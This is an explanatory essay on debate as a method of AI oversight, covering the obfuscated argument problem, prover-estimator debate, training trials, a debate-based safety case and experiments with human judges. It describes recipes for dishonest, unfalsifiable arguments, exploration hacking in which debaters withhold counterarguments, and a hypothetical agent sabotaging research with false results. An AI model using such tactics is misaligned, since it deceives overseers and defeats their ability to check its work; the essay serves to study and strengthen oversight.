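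By the summer of 2020 the team thought a trained honest debater should win under these rules. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for volunteers who knew physics, were very good at argument and deception, and believed a dishonest strategy could win. She also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. The judges had five minutes for the final round. To qualify, they had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would be attentive but not expert.

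### An argument with no visible mistake

The researchers had already encountered a tactic that none of these rules could stop. In 2019, Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She believed that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that a fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster. This seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, and higher pressure makes water squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

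A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but Barnes and colleagues wanted each debate to come down to one small claim. They doubted that people could weigh two large arguments against each other in fields they don't understand. Their rules therefore treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, and the Bernoulli argument passed that test.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, named this the obfuscated argument problem in December 2020. In their definition, a dishonest argument is obfuscated if it meets these conditions:

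1. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong.
2. A small number of flawed steps make it invalid.
3. It is so large that a simple search through it is unlikely to reach a flaw.
4. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

They add that the problem arises only when an honest debater can't persuade the judge that his opponent would have found any flaw in his argument. When he can, the opponent's failure to find one counts in his favour, and he can win. He may be unable to persuade the judge because the claim isn't true, because he doesn't know whether it is, or because he knows it only from experience that he can't put into an argument.

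Theorists had known since 2018 that optimal play in a debate could require more computation than any debater has. According to Barnes and Christiano, the new finding was that people debating in ordinary language could often create such situations on purpose. As far as the two could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

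### The factors of RSA-2048

Their simplest illustration comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number more than 600 digits long, made by multiplying two large primes that are extremely hard to find. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any factors other than 1 and itself. Bob says it does. He runs a test that can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and he offers a proof that the test is reliable.

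Alice says that it has none. She picks a number X and makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. Together they imply her answer. She chooses X so that, as far as anyone knows, each claim is as likely to be the false one as the other. (Strictly, the larger of two prime factors always lies above the square root of their product, so Bob could refute Alice's second claim if it covered every number above X. The example works if her claims cover only the numbers up to the square root, one of which must be the smaller factor.)

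Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is false, but he can't reliably say which, because then he could do the same in every later round and soon find the factor, and computing the factor is beyond him. Guessing won't work either, because he would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row to narrow the range to a single number. Alice needs only one short sentence per round. Lying therefore takes much less work than finding the flaw, even though both debaters are equally able and the judge would recognise the factor at once if he saw it.

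Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would make a debate fail. The proof that Bob's test works is fairly short, so if Alice can't find a mistake in it, there probably isn't one. Her claims cover a vast range of numbers, so Bob's failure to find a factor there proves nothing. Bob might be able to explain this difference to the judge, or the rules could ban arguments that depend on searching a huge range. The example shows how a flaw can be impossible to locate, but a liar would need an argument that looks more like an honest one. Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have sometimes believed faulty proofs for years.

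### How to build one

Their recipe needs no cryptography. The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The sub-claim should be substantial enough to support her answer if assumed, and sound like something an honest debater would say. She then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies her answer.

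The dishonest surveyor in the earlier example blames a cracked wall on shrinking plaster when the foundations are in fact moving. He says that the plasterer applied one thick coat, and that if the coat was thick, shrinkage caused the crack. The first statement is false if the coat was thin, and the second is false if it was thick, because the foundations caused the crack either way. The honest surveyor can't tell which statement is false without cutting into the wall. But he has the cracked brickwork outside as evidence that the foundations are moving, and this proves that the rival argument contains a mistake.

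The dishonest surveyor can defend each statement in the same way, with another fact that nobody has checked. Barnes and Christiano give an exact version in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false. She then splits each assertion in a similar way, which gives four assertions, one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, each 99.9% likely to be true. An honest opponent who is asked about any of them has to agree that it is very likely true, although he knows that one of them is false.

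In a real debate, the liar's sub-claims do not divide so neatly. But Barnes and Christiano argue that after many repetitions, either she is defending something that happens to be true, or she has collected many false claims that she is allowed to assume and can easily use to argue for almost anything.

Barnes and colleagues had described a similar trick for counting. Suppose in the debate about primes, both debaters know the correct total but can only estimate the count for large parts of the range. Alice overstates the total slightly and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. Both of her figures are close to Bob's estimates, so he has to guess which one to dispute. With each guess he loses about half of the remaining errors. If eight errors are scattered over a million numbers, he can expect to have one left after three rounds, with 17 still to go, so his chance of ending on an error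 is about one in 131,000.

### What the judge sees

The dishonest debater can use the same situation in reverse. When the honest side presents a long and correct argument, she can reply that it must contain a mistake but that she doesn't know where. The honest side says that a flaw is unlikely. The judge would hear the same exchange if an honest debater were attacking an obfuscated argument, so it doesn't help him tell the two cases apart.

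Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, just as every step in a sound one is. Suppose an argument's conclusion depends on all of its 1,000 steps, and one step is wrong. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, he has a 2% chance of finding the error. To have a 95% chance, he must check 950. At five minutes per step, that takes about 79 hours.

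Random checking works much better when an argument needs many flaws to reach a false conclusion. If a tenth of the 1,000 steps are wrong, 29 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong step, and they take less than two and a half hours.

The judge can use the same arithmetic to work out how much to conclude from finding no mistakes. Suppose he starts out undecided between a sound argument and one with a single bad step in 1,000. If he checks 20 steps and finds no mistake, he should be 50.5% confident that the argument is sound, so he has learned almost nothing. If the flawed argument instead had 100 bad steps in 1,000, the same 20 checks should make him about 89% confident.

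Choosing which steps to check more cleverly would not help much if nobody has any idea which ones are suspect. Li and colleagues proved this for the case in which the only way to learn whether a step is right is to ask a human to judge it. By their formula, a checker who wants to be right at least 95% of the time about a 1,000-step argument in which every step matters needs at least 900 such judgements, even with an honest debater's help. The proof assumes that nothing is known about a human judgement until someone asks for it. Debaters who know something about where mistakes tend to occur could therefore do better, but the recipe for obfuscated arguments is designed to make that knowledge useless.

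A default rule can't solve the problem either. If the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent can't point to a flaw, obfuscated arguments win. If he rejects every long argument that the opponent calls flawed, the dishonest debater can defeat any correct long argument by calling it flawed.

### Why experts are exposed

An expert who knows the right answer may still fail to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write down an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson step by step. Experts think with concepts that laypeople lack. They may trust those concepts because they have worked many times, and may never have derived them from anything simpler.

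The dishonest debater can therefore choose an argument unrelated to how the expert thinks. In the Bernoulli case, Barnes knew the answer because perpetual motion is impossible. That was enough to show that the rival argument was wrong, but it didn't help her check the argument's claims about pressure in pipes, so she couldn't refute it.

Barnes gave Filan a harder example involving AI. During training, a system may pick up a rule of thumb because it kept working, and that rule may be a good reason for an answer. To defend the rule in a debate, the system could state how well it did on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to dispute one of the figures. But no efficient system would have kept such records. Neither debater could say which figure was wrong, so they couldn't begin narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller parts, as they can when adding up primes.

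The same difficulty affects human argument. An experienced surveyor may recognise a crack caused by moving foundations because he has seen hundreds of them, and be right nearly every time. If a rival asks him to prove the cause to the owner from first principles, he must either build a long argument he has never needed before or ask the owner to trust him.

### Arguments small or robust enough to check

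Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would be likely to find a flaw in it if its conclusion were false. The argument must therefore be small, or robust enough that its conclusion would be false only if many of its steps were. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

This was a considerable retreat for debate as a method of supervision. The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP had suggested that debaters could make enormous arguments trustworthy by showing the judge one path through them. Barnes and Christiano now expected debaters with limited computing power to reach only the much smaller class MA, in which a judge who may use random choices checks a proof of manageable length. They add that if there is enough computing power to check most of the steps, the debaters could write out their arguments in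 full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could look for mistakes. Debate might still let people verify arguments too large for them to read unaided.

It is uncertain how common obfuscated arguments are outside these experiments. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that a dishonest debater can produce them. The researchers had written a number of such arguments and judged that someone could become good at it with practice. Barnes was pessimistic herself and thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped, but she did not think others should necessarily be convinced. The tactic seemed less important in debates without a fixed structure, where a liar has easier methods, such as ambiguity and changing the subject.

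### Whether a judge could recognise them

A judge could learn to distrust obfuscated arguments if they looked different from honest ones. One possible sign that Barnes and Christiano considered is that nobody came to believe the conclusion through the argument presented. But this is also true of some honest arguments, because an expert who relied on intuition must construct a new argument for the judge.

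Obfuscated arguments are long, and a mistake in any one of many steps can ruin them. The researchers wrote out parts of two honest arguments to see whether they avoided these problems, and neither did. In one, about 30 claims covered less than half of the argument. In the other, after more than 20 claims, only one branch had reached a point that the judge could settle. The honest side would probably have lost that argument if the judge had looked at a certain claim that was hard to support with good quotations.

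These partial arguments also showed that a dishonest critic needs to express only slight doubt. Where the two sides disagreed most, the honest debater gave a claim about a 100% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gave it 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim about physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Yet such small doubts add up, because if 30 independent claims each had a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 29%.

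A commenter on their post suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. According to the reply, this was the obvious next step but would probably run into the original difficulty. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will be clean, without being able to justify this to a layperson. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might be suspicious of a complicated argument about forces where a simpler one about energy would do. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and most judges are in that position for most subjects.

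This reply works better in some fields than in others. When people know roughly how long a good proof should be, as with the test showing that RSA-2048 is not prime, a judge can reasonably distrust an opponent who uses a vast argument instead. Mature fields with agreed methods probably offer more signs that an argument is suspect than the researchers' physics puzzles did. But a liar who knows the signs can avoid showing them, since the recipe already involves choosing sub-claims that sound honest.

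The same commenter also asked whether the researchers had tested if other experts could find the mistakes in the obfuscated arguments. They had not done so systematically. The test would have been useful because the researchers wrote many of these arguments themselves, and an author may miss a flaw in her own argument that someone else would find. If a second physicist usually found the flaw within an hour, the arguments would be difficult but not obfuscated. However, according to the reply, people may have little natural talent for obfuscation, and AI systems might be better at it.

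The problem was still open in 2025, when Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* listed it among the remaining difficulties of debate and said that an opponent facing such an argument can do no better than guess at random. The ban on error-sensitive arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* protects the judge but also excludes true arguments that are error-sensitive, because the rules provide no way to distinguish them from false ones.

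## Debate rules meant to defeat hidden flaws

In the debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, an honest debater lost if he couldn't say which step of a false argument was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules that make his task easier. One debater makes an argument, and the other only estimates how likely each part of it is to be true. If the argument hides a flaw that neither debater can find, the second can report his uncertainty without penalty.

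### How the rules work

Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks the claim into sub-claims, with an agreed rule for deriving the claim from them. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims and may also say how they are linked, for example that exactly one of them is false. Alice picks the sub-claim where she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and they debate it next. She therefore has to know where Bob's estimates are wrong, whereas under earlier rules the critic chose what to debate next and had to know where the flaw was.

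Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Her opening reward is larger the more closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. In each later round, her score depends on the gap between the probability Bob previously gave the current claim and the probability his new estimates imply for it. She gains in proportion to the gap if it is in the direction she predicted, and loses if it is in the opposite direction. In the last round, a human judge settles the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses by the gap between Bob's estimate and the judge's finding. The stakes grow by a fixed factor, ρ, in every round.

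Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Let ρ be 2, and let there be one round of sub-claims before the judge's check, so that the three payments are worth at most 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Alice is the dishonest surveyor who blames the crack in the bedroom wall on shrinking plaster. Bob has seen the cracked brickwork outside, so he gives her claim a probability of 0%, and her opening payment is zero. She says that his estimate is too low and offers four sub-claims:

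- The plasterer applied one thick coat.
- He did not let the undercoat dry.
- The heating was on that week.
- The crack appeared within a month.

Alice and Bob have agreed that the plaster is to blame if all four claims are true, and otherwise not. Bob can't tell which claim is false. He says that exactly one is, and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 75% chance of being true. These answers still imply a 0% chance that the plaster is to blame, which is Alice's main claim, so she earns nothing for showing that Bob is inconsistent.

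Alice now picks the thick coat and says that 75% is too low. The judge cuts into the wall to check. She gains 0.25 if the coat is thick and loses 0.75 if it is thin. If Bob's probabilities are right, she wins three times in four and her average gain is zero. Her average gain would also be zero if she bet that 75% is too high. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about which sub-claim is false. If she had admitted at the start that the plaster was not to blame, Bob's estimate would have agreed with her and she would have earned 0.25.

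Bob needs to be able to say how the sub-claims are linked, because if they were independent, a 75% chance for each would imply a 32% chance that all four are true. That would contradict his 0%, and Alice could exploit the difference.

The rules must also stop Bob from lying. Suppose Alice says, truthfully, that the foundations are moving. She and Bob agree that they are moving if at least two of four signs are present, and in fact all four are. Bob again says 0%. To be consistent, he must claim that at most one sign is present, so his probabilities for the four signs can add up to no more than 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or lower. Alice picks that sign, the judge checks it, and she gains at least 0.75. If Bob instead admits all four signs, he contradicts his first estimate and pays her 0.5. An honest Bob would have paid only 0.25.

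### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem gives a guarantee for each side. If Alice can correctly answer every sub-claim in her argument, and the argument is stable in a sense defined below, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of rounds of sub-claims. This bound is 1/4 in the example, and it holds however much computing power Bob has.

For any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that takes comparable computation and limits her average earnings to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin that shrinks as Bob computes more. Alice therefore earns the most by answering correctly. Unlike doubly-efficient debate, these rules never require her to write out the whole argument.

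The researchers conclude that Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. They therefore recommend training Bob several times for each time they train Alice.

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it gives no practical way to find one. In the proof, Bob starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely, and his estimates are corrected whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. He needs only a limited number of corrections, but computing each one requires the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. Trainers have to hope that ordinary training will find such a Bob. The theorem's bound on his computation also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a round. This factor is 4,096 for four sub-claims and more than a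 billion for ten.

As under the original rules, the debaters must be roughly matched. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models.

### Which arguments are stable

Stability limits how much small errors about sub-claims can change the conclusion. Suppose the answer to each of a claim's sub-claims has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable at that claim if the probability of reaching the wrong conclusion about it is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. This must hold for every ε above zero, and at every claim the debate might reach when Alice breaks up the question in her usual way.

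The argument from four signs meets this condition with ρ = 2. Since all four signs are present and two would be enough, the conclusion fails only if at least three answers are wrong. The expected number of wrong answers is at most 4ε, so the probability of three or more is at most a third of that, or about 1.33ε.

A sound argument of 1,000 steps whose conclusion requires every step to be true fails it badly. Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He is then off by only 0.1 percentage points on each step but completely wrong about the conclusion, so ρ would have to be at least 1,000. If the game has ρ = 2 and a single round, Alice can pick any step, have the judge confirm it, and earn 0.001 instead of the 0.25 she deserves. A dishonest Alice whose 1,000 steps contain one hidden flaw would earn zero on average, so the rules still barely distinguish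 a sound long argument from an obfuscated one.

Splitting the argument into halves does not help. Each split is stable with ρ = 2, but Alice needs ten rounds to reach a single step, and the factor compounds to 1,024.

Instability therefore makes the rules less useful without helping a dishonest Alice. Alice can lose credit for a true answer if her only argument for it is fragile, but Bob can still stop her gaining from false ones. Trainers can tell when she has lost credit this way because her average reward falls below a known threshold.

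Alice can often make a fragile argument stable by supporting each point with several independent pieces of evidence and going by the majority. If three surveyors are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time. But if all three copied the same earlier report, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. When Alice uses this technique, safety depends on the evidence being independent, but the rules include no check for this. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

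In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the researchers expect stability to hold with a small ρ where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments. They hope most of the other important arguments are mathematical, in which case debaters could write those parts as computer-checked proofs. But Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

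Many arguments probably mix the two kinds. A doctor may have five independent signs of a disease, but the case for a particular operation also requires that the scan belongs to this patient, that the patient can tolerate the anaesthetic, and that nothing simpler would work. A few necessary conditions do little harm, because ρ stays small. Software is harder, since one wrong line among thousands can make a program fail. The researchers suggest that Alice could defend her code with many overlapping tests, so that her case does not depend on any single test. This would work only if the tests did not all miss the same bug.

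In the discussion of the post, Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed a more awkward test case. The debaters, but not the judge, can read a textbook's proof of a theorem, and they debate whether it uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof would naturally appear in a textbook. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this case.

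### Criticism and a simpler set of rules

Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she wrote that the rules don't solve the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce the problem. She thought the hard part had always been accepting sound arguments that look obfuscated, and the stability assumption excludes many of those. Irving agreed with her assessment.

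She saw two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, or that honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. She thought the honest side in her own physics debates might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The other is a set of rules that can detect whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to know where a flaw would be. Mathematicians understand the test for prime numbers that well, because they can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, but nobody has that understanding when searching for a factor of a huge number.

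Li and colleagues kept the restriction to stable arguments and simplified the other rules. In their version, Alice states which of her sub-claims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim to dispute. He can pick at random, as in the earlier example of the misreported papers, and with suitable weights he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim in each round.

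Their guarantee is stronger in two ways. It applies to every question, whereas the earlier theorem allows Alice to be wrong on a few. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer needs a reply tailored to Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable.

The drawback is that the debate must be repeated many times. Suppose a debate has five rounds, and in each one Alice relies on a two-thirds majority of 99 papers, for which ρ is about 4. Bob's chance of following a false claim in every round may be as low as 1 in 1,024, so people would have to run the debate thousands of times to be confident of catching a lie. That is still far less work than checking all of the roughly 9.5 billion branches.

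No other rules can do much better without further assumptions about human judgement. Li and colleagues proved that any method needs on the order of ρ^*d* human judgements to find a flaw if it treats human judgement as a black box, seeing the answers but not how people reach them.

Theorists have a good reason for treating human judgement as a black box. Shamir's method of questioning a single adviser, for example, fails once the calculation has to consult human judgement. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone can consult a black box, and a common rule of thumb in this field is that results about human oversight should relativise. This is only a minimum requirement, because the black box represents the limits of people's insight but not those of the machines. Prover-estimator debate accounts for the machines' limits separately, by measuring how much more computation Bob needs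 than Alice.

### A first attempt at training

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the theory should centre on learning. Early theory assumed an AI that could already solve the problem and dealt with how a person could check the answer, but real systems have to learn to solve it.

Language models learned little in the first attempt to train them with prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small Llama models from Meta, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, to debate questions about long passages of text, and larger models stood in for the human judge. The accuracy of the smallest model playing Bob hovered around 60% without a clear upward trend, while Alice's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate after training, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob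 gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the failure is structural and that current training methods can't learn from the theory's incentives. They acknowledge that the models were small and the debates shallow, and that they never tested arguments with hidden flaws. They also trained Bob directly to match the larger models' verdicts instead of giving him the opposite of Alice's reward, as the rules require. The models couldn't break a question into relevant parts, so they were a poor test of rules for debating those parts. But the experiment does show that the right incentives are not enough to get training started.

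### What debate training would have to get right

Even if training works, a developer needs further premises to conclude that the resulting system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out these premises as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in the sketch is a hypothetical, slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company, which might sabotage research, for instance by reporting false results.

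| What must hold | Status |
|---|---|
| At equilibrium, the system gives honest answers to all but a small share of questions | Proved for questions with stable arguments that the system knows how to make; assumed that enough useful questions are of this kind |
| Training gets close to the equilibrium | Assumed; Guan and Hou's test with small models failed |
| The system does not avoid winning strategies during training | Assumed; no reliable method exists |
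| Human judges are right often enough about the questions that reach them | Assumed for this use |
| Continued training keeps the system honest while people use it | Proved in theory if the reward is accurate; assumed for real systems |
| The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster | Assumed, with arguments for one restricted setting |

The third condition concerns exploration hacking, in which a system deliberately avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. Two debaters might both withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning it. Training would then appear to converge even though better play was available. Buhl and colleagues suggest several checks, such as freezing Alice and training Bob further to see whether her reward falls. They strongly expect that researchers will also need new methods for examining the model's internals.

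The theorem allows some errors, so the sketch covers only uses in which a few bad decisions do little damage. It also excludes questions that involve value judgements. One copy of the system advises researchers but can't run code. Another runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Training continues throughout, because new kinds of question might otherwise make the system less honest.

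Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case for safety on this basis. UK AISI, the government institute where all four worked, also describes every existing set of debate rules, including prover-estimator debate, as insufficient in some way.

The theorems assume the condition on human judges, so it is easy to overlook. A commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if people always found cheerful claims probable and gloomy ones improbable. Alice writes the sub-claims, so she could word them to exploit this bias, and Bob would have to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving called this a big issue. He explained that debate is a shortcut for a computation involving an enormous number of human judgements, and if those are biased, even the full computation may give an unsafe answer. He was particularly worried about automated safety research, for which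 many organisations plan to use such methods, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

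## Whether people pick the true side after hearing both

An honest debater who finds the flaw in a false argument still has to get the judge to see it. The theorems assume that judges will see it, with a small rate of error. Experimenters test this assumption by counting how often people side with the honest debater on questions with known answers. Since 2022, the results have ranged from no benefit to 88% accuracy. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of evidence debaters could show the judge.

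### Two experiments without a gain

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write one convincing argument for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and another for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text saw both arguments before choosing an answer, but the arguments did not make them more accurate.

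Neither side could reply to the other in that experiment, so a writer defending a falsehood could leave out whatever would disprove it. In a second paper, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the group added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them, and the group concluded that debate is not a helpful format for such questions.

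These results are evidence that debate does not help judges. They are weaker evidence about whether judges recognise flaws, because a judge cannot recognise a flaw that the honest writer never pointed out, and a single round of replies leaves little room to pursue one.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at the same university got a positive result with longer debates and better debaters (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). They used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a dataset of hard reading-comprehension questions. They kept a question only if most readers got it wrong after 45 seconds with the story, every reader with unlimited time got it right, and the answer depended on more than a sentence or two. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one.

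Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, and twelve of them belonged to the university's debate team. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. In each turn, a debater wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted these quotations, so the judge knew they were word for word. The judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate, and gave a probability for each answer after every round.

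Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which one side argued without an opponent. If the opponent made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Before 91% of the debates, they gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. The highest accuracy they could have reached was probably about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

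Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges also needed more from consultants before deciding. A consultancy lasted four rounds on average and revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with 2.7 rounds and 3.5% for a debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains some credibility when the opponent can't refute it, whereas a consultant has to back up everything with quotations.

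The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies, so in consultancies they would have done better by saying 50% and stopping. Overconfidence partly explains the low scores, because a judge who gives the right answer a 1% chance loses more than six points. In debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

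The team also tried GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, in place of the human advocates. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so the researchers detected no benefit from adding an opponent. Judges rejected GPT-4's answer in 87% of its dishonest consultancies but accepted it in only 74% of its honest ones. GPT-4 was unconvincing even when it argued for the truth, since it quoted less than people did and often reused its quotations.

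Michael and colleagues ran human debates from February 2023 but added consultancies only in June, and the participants changed over those months, which weakens the comparison between the two. Most of the judges had experience in competitive debating, and they learned the right answer after every session, so they may have done better than most people would.

### Model debaters chosen for persuasiveness

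*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story but had GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, argue both sides. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words in total. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

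These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, which is better than chance, presumably because some answers sound more likely than others. This baseline comes from 480 judgements on a separate set of 24 questions, so debate's gain of 28 percentage points over it is approximate. The gain is still far too large to be explained by easier questions.

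Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Judges had a fairly good idea of when they were right. Discarding every verdict given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had a model draft 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which could not see the story, chose the version most likely to persuade a judge. In a tournament among 20 debaters of varying strength, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debaters did better when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was largest for the most persuasive debaters. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Human judges saw fewer kinds of debater, but their results suggest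 the same pattern. In 519 judgements of two weaker models, people were less accurate after debates than in any experiment with GPT-4 models, where their accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%.

In this setting, the more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations, chose longer ones and invented fewer. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore also selected for good evidence, which the honest side usually had more of. Selection might have a different effect in debates where nobody can verify quotations.

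### Why judges sided with the dishonest debater

Both teams reread the sessions in which judges chose the wrong side and recorded the causes. Michael and colleagues reviewed about 24 wrong verdicts from debates between people, and Khan and colleagues reviewed 161, roughly 60 of them from debates. The table gives the share of wrong debate verdicts that had each cause. A verdict can have more than one cause.

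| Cause of the wrong verdict | Human debaters (2023) | GPT-4-Turbo debaters (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater failed to use important evidence | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater did not properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge missed a clear point or misread the debate | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | Not counted | 26% |
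| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |
| Rhetoric and style swayed the judge | 8% | Not counted |

When judges chose the wrong side, the most common cause was that the honest debater never showed them the decisive passage, which was not the judges' fault. The clearest failures of recognition, in which the honest debater made a clear point and the judge missed it, occurred in about nine of the 154 human debates (6%) and about 3% of the debates between models. Adding every judge who followed a false intuition raises the human figure to at most 10%. People who pay attention therefore seem to recognise a flaw in a story most of the time when someone shows it to them.

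Consultancies went wrong for another reason. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in the 2023 study and 74% in the 2024 study, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. If the judge asks whether any passage points the other way, a dishonest consultant can say no, just as an honest one would if there were none. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage.

Both teams expected more skilled honest debaters to make fewer mistakes, and hoped that accuracy would rise as a result. But they examined only the debates that the dishonest side won. In some of the others, the judge may have been right because the dishonest debater missed a better lie. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this, but say such mistakes are hard to find because someone would have to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. In Khan and colleagues' study, models assigned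 a wrong answer often simply conceded, and the researchers had to rewrite the instructions and choose plausible wrong answers to make this less common. Some of the honest side's advantage may therefore come from the models' tendency to avoid lying.

### How verified quotations favour the honest side

The information asymmetry in these experiments helps the honest debater. Verified quotations work like uncovered pixels in the digit game, because the dishonest debater can choose which ones to show but can't forge them. The researchers also kept only questions on which every careful reader agreed, so the story as a whole supports the right answer and the honest debater usually has more to quote.

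The judge in these experiments can also understand any passage on seeing it. Outside them, experts often know more than laypeople about how to reason from the evidence, and a layperson may read every relevant document without seeing what follows from it. The experiments therefore largely assume that a dispute eventually reaches steps the judge can settle.

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations help a judge by having GPT-4-Turbo judge three kinds of debate. It was least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. Its accuracy fell in between when debaters could do both, as in the usual format, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest side. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with people, but 81% of the human judges who answered a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations.

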